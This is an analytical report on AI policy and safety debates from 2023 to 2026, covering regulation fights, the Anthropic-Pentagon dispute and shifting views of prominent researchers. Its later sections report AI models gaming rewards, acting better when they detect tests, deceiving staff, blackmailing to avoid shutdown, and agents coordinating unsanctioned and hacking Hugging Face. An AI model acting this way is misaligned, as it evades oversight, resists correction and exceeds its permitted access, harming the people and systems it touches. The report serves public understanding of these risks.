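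OpenAI opposed the bill because it wanted the federal government to handle the matter. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li worried that companies might stop publishing open models, which anyone can download and alter, if they were held responsible for what strangers did with them. Other opponents thought the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent were too speculative to legislate about. But Elon Musk backed the bill, and after Wiener softened it, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

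The cost threshold weakens the complaint that the bill would crush start-ups, since very few could spend $100 million on training one model. The argument about open models is better, because many start-ups build on models that Meta gives away and would have suffered if Meta had stopped, even though the bill placed no duty on them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it covered too little, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it covered too much, applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions even when nobody used it in a risky setting. He did not accept the accelerationists' reasoning. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and his first objection is an argument for a broader law. Exactly a year later he signed SB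 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

### Little Tech and Donald Trump

While California debated the bill, Andreessen took up national politics with Ben Horowitz, his firm's co-founder. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to start-ups. They noted that American productivity growth is lower than before the 1970s, and blamed economic stagnation on established companies that use regulation to keep competitors out. Falling research productivity in chip design counts against this explanation, as it did against Thiel's.

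Their second reason, which has little to do with competition, was that American technology pays for the American military power that protects it. They promised to support or oppose politicians of either party based on how the politicians treated start-ups.

Eleven days later they explained on their firm's podcast why they were backing Donald Trump. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt and a harsh critic of both men, has published long extracts. Trump's platform promised to repeal President Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI. Horowitz said Trump had told them over dinner that AI was "very scary", but that America had to win because a Chinese victory would be very bad for the world. Horowitz thought this more sensible than the Biden administration's complicated theories. He compared rules for future AI to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that went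 500 miles an hour and couldn't be controlled. He would regulate AI once something happened that required it.

Horowitz's rule is the same as Thierer's and has the same limits. Trump's reason is different from theirs. He values AI because it helps America defeat China, so he has reason to leave companies alone while they serve that purpose and to give them orders when he thinks they don't.

### Washington changes sides

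On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order telling AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule restricting exports of advanced AI, and in June it dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute.

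David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 and kept his position at his firm, Craft Ventures. He said a "doomer industrial complex" was using fear to capture regulators. He also argued for selling more American chips to China, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful AI chips there in return for a quarter of the revenue.

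The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, was the plan's primary staff drafter, according to the Hoover Institution. The plan listed more than 90 measures to remove regulations, build data centres and power stations, and export American AI. It was less dismissive of danger than Vance's speech. It also proposed that the government evaluate the most capable models for national security risks and support research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

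Fortune (2025) wrote that week that people worried about AI were unlikely to regain their influence through philosophical arguments, and expected them to regain it only if something went wrong and the public pushed back.

Alongside the plan, Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". According to Lawfare, it forbids federal agencies from buying models that fail to pursue objective truth. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that control over what AI may say would grow into censorship. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone has an incentive to train it to suit the government.

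### State laws and campaign money

With no federal law on AI safety, the states were free to write their own. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so officials also lobbied. Platformer reports that in the spring of 2026 they were pressing Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills.

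The best argument for overriding the states is that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state would in effect set the rules for all fifty. But this argument supports a single national standard, and the 2025 bill included none to replace the state laws. The argument also conflicts with Beff Jezos's praise for the variety of American states' Covid policies.

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants light national rules instead of state ones, started in August 2025 with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports candidates who favour AI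 safeguards.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and kill targets with no human involved. The Trump administration accepted both limits when it expanded the deal in July 2025. It later demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree.

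Anthropic refused. That day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). He also called Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026). The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) that neither man cited any legal authority. The formal orders that followed in March were narrower, giving the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and forbidding contractors to use them in defence work.

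Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The government made its best argument at a July hearing, which Parloff (2026) recorded live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. It argued that nobody can inspect a large AI model the way a soldier can take apart a rifle to check it, and that any update might contain a new restriction its maker hasn't disclosed. The government's lawyer gave up the wider boycott, saying Hegseth had no legal power beyond military procurement.

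The courts disagreed about the two designations. In August a judge in California threw out one, which she found to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some tasks, so the government could now try to use this law against any of them.

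### A model taken off the market

By May the administration was reconsidering its view of AI safety. Anthropic had let about 50 companies try Mythos, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House opposed giving 70 more companies access. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their models early, and officials discussed making these reviews formal.

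On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details, and that officials seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that found only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Outsiders couldn't check this because the government published neither the order nor its evidence.

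Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the department used its power to tell companies privately that they need an export licence. Officials had often used this power to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had changed. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This suggests officials were worried about what the models could do and weren't only pursuing a quarrel with Anthropic, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

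### Ball, Masnick and the silence of the investors

Dean Ball had left the government by the time Hegseth acted, and he broke with it publicly within days. In *Clawed*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional on 2 March, he conceded that a private company probably shouldn't set military policy through a contract. But he argued that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and told its suppliers not to accept such terms. He called the threat to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor an attempt at "corporate murder". If the threat were carried out, he wrote, Google, Amazon and Nvidia would have to sell their shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic could no longer buy chips or rent computers.

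Ball thought this undermined private property, because a company that can't refuse the government's terms without risking destruction doesn't really own what it sells. He expected investors to demand higher returns from AI companies as a result, which would mean fewer data centres.

Ball still held all four premises. In *2023*, an essay he wrote for Hyperdimensional later that month, he still called technology's effect on people overwhelmingly good and explained why he was not a "doomer". He was applying premise 3 to a government that claimed to share it. The libertarian magazine Reason sided with him. Its article *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) called the designation a punishment rather than a policy.

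Masnick accused Andreessen and Horowitz of inconsistency. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) quotes Andreessen's earlier claim that Biden's approach would bring "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined by the Communists and Fascists". Yet by the end of June, after Trump had gone further than Biden, Masnick had heard no protest from Andreessen or Horowitz. He concluded that they had wanted access to power all along, noting that they had spent much of the 2024 podcast complaining that Biden and his officials wouldn't meet them.

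The two could partly defend themselves. Horowitz had always allowed for regulation once a danger appeared, and a model that can break into computers may count as one. They had promised to defend start-ups, and Anthropic was no longer one. They may also have objected privately, since Anthropic's experience showed how damaging a public quarrel could be. But a secret order with no published evidence is hard to reconcile with anything they wrote in 2024, and they had quickly and publicly condemned much milder measures.

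### Markets, China and money

Belief in free markets, rivalry with China and commercial interest were all reasons to repeal Biden's order, so the repeal doesn't show which mattered most. The decisions to allow sales of advanced chips to China and to take a share of the revenue are better evidence, because these motives conflicted. People who mainly feared China had good reason to oppose the sales, though Sacks argued that Chinese companies would come to depend on American technology. Nvidia plainly gained from the sales. A strict free-trader would have welcomed them but not the government's share of the revenue.

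None of the three motives explains the treatment of Anthropic well. Hegseth's threat interfered with private contracts and frightened investors. It also weakened one of America's strongest AI companies, and Ball pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had not been given the same label. More likely motives were political hostility and a wish to keep the military from depending on a supplier that sets conditions.

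The reactions help distinguish the accelerationists' motives. Ball and Reason objected on free-market grounds to the treatment of Anthropic, whose politics they mostly didn't share. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm has invested in Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI, apparently didn't object. This fits commercial interest better than principle, but the sample is small.

The movement achieved some of its aims. It got the Biden order and the export rule repealed, and Congress passed no licensing law. But it failed to override state regulation, and California has a safety law. Government review of new models also returned within sixteen months of the Biden order's repeal. Techdirt reports that the White House did not intend to publish its framework for those reviews, so start-ups could not read the standards their models would have to meet.

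Congress had also passed no law setting out when the government may stop a model's release. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, officials may have only private, one-off orders to use. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process with published rules and technical evidence. Such a law would have restricted the officials who sent the letter of 12 June as well as AI companies.

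## Optimists who grew worried as AI began to act on its own, 2023 to early 2026

While the Trump administration was repealing AI rules in 2025, some people who had built AI systems or told others not to fear them were becoming more worried. Few had defended all four premises of technological optimism, and most belonged to no movement. They came to treat AI as an exception largely because of what they saw AI systems do.

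### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In *AI Risks*, Schneier (2023) recalls that for years both had argued with critics who doubted that a computer could ever imitate the human mind. But they expected machines smarter than people to be a long way off. Hinton guessed 30 to 50 years or more.

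In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains, and had come to suspect that digital computers already had a better method. The connection strengths in a neural network are just numbers, so engineers can run thousands of identical copies, let each learn from different data, and average the changes. Every copy then has what all the others learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to explain things in sentences. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, whereas copies of a large network can exchange around a trillion numbers.

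This explains how machines could come to know far more than any person, but not why they would do harm. Hinton explained the harm with the older argument that more control would help a system achieve almost any goal. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with both men, replied that language models understand too little of the physical world to be close to human intelligence, and that engineers could build safe goals into later systems.

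Bengio had also expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. In 2023 he began to think that 5 to 20 years was plausible, which left much less time to solve alignment. He had known the arguments for worrying for years, but by his own account he had looked away because researchers want to feel that their work is good for the world. This suggests that the earlier calm of AI's builders was weak evidence of safety. It doesn't show that the danger is real, and wishful thinking can also lead people to become alarmed if alarm makes their work seem important.

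### Carlini and the GPT-2 dinner

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, describes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco in 2019 to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. He went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reason, because he was judging a model too weak to hurt anyone while the people he argued with were worried about its successors.

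He is still excited by what language models can do, and says this is why he worries about society. Many harmful acts are rare because they take people's time and need people willing to do them. Suppose a fraudster has to pay $200 for the research behind a convincing personal email, and one victim in a hundred sends him $5,000. He collects an average of $50 per email, so he loses $150 on each one. If a language model does the research for $1, he makes $49 per email and has a reason to write to everybody.

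The same applies to surveillance. A government that watches its citizens needs staff, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Carlini expects machines to do the work more cheaply and without that risk. He also fears mass unemployment, and gave at least a 10% chance that American unemployment would pass 10% within five years if the government did nothing. He thinks human extinction is less likely than any of these harms and would come after them, so people should prepare for the nearer dangers first. He admits this order would not hold if AI improved itself too fast for anyone to react.

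Telephones and the internet also made surveillance cheaper, so Carlini's argument partly counts against premise 2, that technology does good by default. His own history also suggests a reply, since Congress and the courts limited wiretapping when it spread in America, and cheap AI can screen suspicious emails as well as write them. This is a fair answer where courts work, but it doesn't help people whose own government is watching them.

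A sceptic could also count the GPT-2 dinner as a false alarm. But Carlini also mentioned the danger of models finding unknown flaws in important software, which he thought too obvious to need arguing. Just over a year later, American officials treated Anthropic's Mythos as a national security risk for much the same reason. Carlini wrote his essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, so he had some reason to share Anthropic's outlook, though his worries may equally have led him to join.

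### Jack Clark's creature in the dark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But when people turn the light on AI, he said, they find a real creature, and some companies are spending heavily to persuade them that it is only clothes.

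Clark calls himself a "true technology optimist", by which he means that he thinks AGI is possible and may come soon. A pessimist, in his terms, thinks it is impossible. Someone can therefore be an optimist about AI's capability and still be terrified of it. Clark is also fairly hopeful that people can align AI, but he says success isn't certain.

Clark came to this view slowly. He had been a sceptical technology journalist who had watched many fads come and go. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin because its makers used more data and computing power than anyone before. Then AlphaGo beat the world's best Go player after playing the equivalent of thousands of years of games. Clark joined OpenAI soon after it began and watched its language models improve as they grew. After a decade of this he stopped expecting the improvement to end, and he now sees no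 technical obstacle ahead. A trend can still stop without warning, but Clark's forecast has a better basis than a single impressive demonstration.

He is afraid partly because engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. They choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows. In December 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published an example from a boat-racing video game. The researchers rewarded the program for its score, hoping that it would learn to win races. Instead it learned to keep circling a high-scoring target, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race.

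Clark thinks chatbots have the same problem, since a reward for seeming helpful can produce flattery. In the same issue of his newsletter, he describes a study by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon researchers in which 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did. On average, the models said the user was not at fault in 51% of the cases where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

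An optimist can answer that people have long made good use of things they grew and only half understood, such as yeast and dogs, and made them safe by watching and testing them. Faults such as a boat going round in circles are easy to spot. This answer is good as long as the tests work, which is why Clark's second reason matters. He was troubled by signs of "situational awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, which sometimes behaved as if it knew that it was an AI system. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that the model could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered the inner workings of a test model so that it would act as though nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

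Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of its real tasks. If it fails at the same rate in tests, its chance of getting through 500 of them without a failure is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1%. But if it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, its failure rate in tests falls to 0.1%, and its chance of passing all 500 rises to 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%.

Clark says his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious, and the calculation supports this. A program can detect the marks of a test as a spam filter detects spam. But he goes further when he says that such a system will "surely eventually" think about how it would like to be designed. His evidence doesn't show that it will have such wishes, and his metaphor of a creature makes the step from detecting a test to having wishes seem smaller than it is.

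His third reason is that AI had begun to help build its successors. A few years earlier it had been useless for this, and then it made programmers slightly faster. By 2025 it was writing parts of the tools and training code for the next systems, with growing independence. Clark did not claim this was already recursive self-improvement. Three months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

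Clark's remedy is openness. He thinks experts should spend less time persuading the public of their own theories and more time listening to unions, religious leaders and others. He says people who are anxious about jobs, mental health or misaligned systems should force AI companies to publish what they know about those subjects. He expects that a crisis will eventually make drastic laws possible, and he wants the facts to be available by then. Disclosure alone wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous system, but it suits someone who is frightened and unsure what to do.

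### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, responded to the speech by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Sacks was applying Andreessen's argument about Baptists and bootleggers, and treating Clark as a bootlegger.

Anthropic does gain from its reputation for safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that this reputation has helped the company win large corporate customers, which fits Nielsen's argument about the commercial value of alignment.

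But the laws that Anthropic supported, such as California's SB 53, fit the accusation poorly. Amodei says the company took care to have them exempt smaller developers, so the burden falls on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. Clark's worry also seems to predate Anthropic. The boat example appeared about four years before he and others left OpenAI to found the company, and he remembers being a little frightened in the days of GPT-2. Outsiders can also check his evidence about rewards and tests without trusting his motives.

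### Noah Smith on machines that only talk

In March 2023, a few months before Smith endorsed most of Andreessen's manifesto, his *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023) listed the ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, mass suicide and extermination by robots. He could find no plausible way for a language model to cause any of them, since all it did was talk, and only when someone told it to.

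Smith argued that a language model couldn't fire missiles or direct robots unless people did something absurd with its text. A terrorist might use it to learn how to make a weapon, but the method would come from published sources that a search engine could also find. If it tried to talk people into destroying themselves, it would first have to talk some of them into smaller harms, which would put everyone on guard. He accepted that AGI might kill us, but doubted that language models brought it any closer. Readers objected that people were worried about how quickly AI was improving, and that hardly anyone feared the chatbots of the day.

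Smith publicly changed his mind in February 2026. On 13 February, Smith (2026) argued in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that humanity's destiny was now mostly out of its hands. Surprised readers asked what had happened to his optimism. A few days later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) put the change down partly to his pet rabbit's illness and his own bad mood. He had grown up on science fiction and had always expected something smarter to replace humans, though he hoped it would be friendly, but now he feared that AI might get everyone killed.

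Smith thought his earlier argument held for chatbots but not for language models in general. Computer code is also a language, and it is easier for a model to learn than English because a machine can test a program by running it. He had not foreseen that people would soon describe the software they wanted and let AI write all of it. This turned a system that could only talk into an AI agent that could affect anything software controls.

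He still doubted that robots would rise up soon. To do without people, an AI would have to control mines, chip factories and robot production, and robots were still crude. He also expected a superintelligence to prefer peaceful coexistence, since cleverer people and richer societies tend to be less violent. This is a weaker form of the young Yudkowsky's hope, and the orthogonality thesis counts against it. Rich societies are peaceful partly because they gain from trade with their neighbours, but a machine that ran its own mines and factories might not need to trade with anyone.

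Starvation worried Smith more. Almost all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and AI will soon write most of that software. If it stopped working, people might no longer know how to repair it. Smith cited an Anthropic experiment in which programmers who had used AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had just done. But he was reassured that many AI companies compete, since farmers could ask one company's AI to fix what another's had broken. Robin Hanson had relied on competition in a similar way. Amodei replies that the companies use similar training methods, so their systems may fail together.

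Competition between AI companies also does not protect against the danger that Smith feared most, a terrorist with an engineered virus. The farmers would need only one honest AI, but the terrorist could carry out his attack if he defeated the safeguards of any one AI. Smith imagines him telling an AI to design a hundred viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal to 90% of those infected, with a long delay before symptoms appear. The AI would then hack into automated laboratories to produce them.

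Smith doesn't know whether this is possible. He expects competition to push laboratories, like software companies, to remove people wherever machines are cheaper. He therefore doubts premise 2 as well as premise 4, because here he distrusts what the market would do by default.

### How much AI helps someone make a virus

Smith's main evidence is a test that researchers from the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and other organisations wrote with the help of virologists. It measured how well people and AI models could troubleshoot difficult laboratory procedures. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. These results weaken his 2023 argument about search engines, because such practical advice is often missing from published papers.

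But answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing one. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. In results published in 2026, 5.2% of those with AI completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

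The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help, because only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the true success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about three times out of four. The group with AI did slightly better in four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

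Amodei writes that, according to Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic and the trial's researchers weren't measuring the same thing. He now worries mainly about people with a science degree but no training in biology. They might gain more than complete beginners, and newer models might help both groups more.

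Claus Wilke, a computational biologist who has designed viruses, gave the most informed reply to Smith. Belshaw quotes him at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between killing people and spreading. Ordinary flu infects the upper airways, so it passes easily from person to person. The bird flu H5N1 infects the lower lungs, which makes it deadlier but harder to catch. Nobody has done the basic research needed to make a virus that is both as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as ordinary flu, and Wilke thinks that expecting AI to do so without years of experiments is closer to religion than to science. He considers Covid nearly ideal as a pandemic virus because many cases were mild enough for people to ignore.

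Wilke's point about experiments is strong, but his trade-off is a less reliable limit, because smallpox spread well and killed about 30% of the unvaccinated people who caught it. Even if the trade-off held, a virus no worse than Covid could kill millions. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that researchers have used AI to create viruses that are new to science. These infect only bacteria and are more than 90% similar to known viruses, so they are far from what Smith imagines, but they show that AI can design a working virus.

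Some of the obvious barriers are also weak. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic DNA filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Clark describes another study in his newsletter, in which researchers used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. Screening software missed some of the new versions even after an update.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own fears concerns motive. People with the skill to make a plague usually have careers and a lot to lose. AI might give the skill to disturbed people who lack it now, but many of them may not have the patience for months of laboratory work. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes possible, but he expects the risk to add up over several years and millions of people. The novice trial and Wilke's argument are good reasons to doubt Smith's hundred superviruses,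 but they are less reassuring about a trained and patient group that wants to cause one more pandemic.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei (2024) predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, that AI could make major biological discoveries come at least ten times as fast. In January 2026, he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it.

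But Amodei began the first essay by denying that he was a pessimist and explaining why he usually wrote about risks. He thought market forces would bring most of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people could do a great deal to change the risks. He also disliked how AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their products. In the second essay he still expects "a hugely better world" if people act carefully, and says the odds are good. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the second essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. Kahn also found the warnings familiar, though in starker language, and saw some new remedies, such as higher taxes on the enormous fortunes that Amodei expects AI to create.

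Both essays are about "powerful AI", which he defines in almost the same words each time as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work by itself for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His forecast also changed little. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, and in 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away. By then he was more confident that it would come within a few years.

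His evidence had changed more. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil, and it began to deceive and undermine employees who gave it instructions. In another, they told Claude it would be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. In a third, they told it not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers largely fixed this by telling it that cheating was welcome because it would help them find faults in the tasks.

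Critics say that such experiments trap the model into behaving badly. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating occurred in training tasks Anthropic actually uses. This is a good answer about the cheating, but the blackmail scenario was artificial, so it shows what a model can do but not how often it would do it in normal use.

Amodei rejects roughly what Andreessen claimed, that AI can't turn dangerous because a machine has no source of bad impulses. He also rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. In his experience, neat theories about AI behaviour are often wrong, and models pick up many human-like characters from the text they are trained on rather than one fixed goal. Some of those characters could still be dangerous. A defender of the power-seeking argument can reply that companies are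 training AI to pursue goals over longer and longer tasks, which should make it more single-minded. Amodei himself says that models become more coherent as they get more capable.

On most other technologies he sounds like Thierer. In 2024 he complained that regulation or misplaced fear had held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, and that clinical trial rules cause unnecessary delay. In 2026 he still wanted AI laws to be as light as possible, starting with transparency and tightening only if the evidence grew stronger. He resembles the engineer described at the start of this report, who gives up the fourth premise and little else. Clark's memories suggest that Amodei had given it up by about 2019.

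Kahn reads the second essay as partly a marketing message, because the dangers Amodei describes call for the kind of product Anthropic sells. Amodei does often mention Claude's written principles, but he also says that filters against requests for help with biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some models, which a company interested only in sales would have little reason to pay.

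He was much less willing to slow AI down. He called stopping it, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would catch up, and if all the democracies did, China and other autocracies would carry on. At most, he hoped to deny autocracies advanced chips, which might give democracies a few years' lead to build AI more carefully. His argument holds only if rivals can't agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. Less than eight months later he asked the whole industry to slow down together, a clearer change of mind than anything in the two essays.

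## The incidents of summer 2026 and the call to slow down

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had supposedly isolated them from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

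On 26 August OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reviews. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, METR's review also found that agents sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed.

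The damage was small and nobody was hurt. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto concedes that such hacks may show negligence rather than a technology beyond control. Better isolation would probably have stopped this hack. But OpenAI needed the isolation because its agents would attack strangers' computers for a better score, much as the boat in Clark's example crashed into walls for points. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

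In late July, about a month before the reviews came out, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted governments and companies to have "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026).

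### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei took up their phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He begins with the benefits he expects from AI, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. So he has as much personal reason as anyone to take the harm of delay seriously.

In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. Studying them to make later systems safe seemed to him like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models lie, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

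This is a claim about *d*, the quantity in the break-even rule that measures how much a year's delay reduces the risk of catastrophe. Amodei thinks *d* was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. He gives no figure, but he plainly expects more than the roughly 0.7 percentage points that would justify a year's delay for people now alive. His argument explains why someone could consistently oppose a pause then and want a slowdown now. It is less convincing as a defence of his view in 2023, because during a pause companies could have secured their computers and governments could have passed laws without needing an advanced model to study.

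Two developments changed Amodei's mind. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. He had an interest in saying so, but METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The other development was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can work together towards something their makers didn't intend. But Amodei's date is a guess, because the incident can't show how quickly the agents' abilities will grow.

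He proposes three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law would forbid such a deal.
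3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and work out how to verify them.

Pacing in this sense lets training continue while giving companies time to align their models and outsiders time to confirm that they have. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it doesn't overtake the United States while American companies slow down.

In January Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable because rivals would catch up with anyone who held back. He has not abandoned that argument, and the second and third steps of his plan are meant to address it. The plan therefore depends on whether rivals can check on one another, and The New Indian Express doubts that they can. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect them from a distance, but not underground. Amodei compares a limit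 on self-improvement to the SALT treaties on missiles, but satellites can count missile silos, while a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

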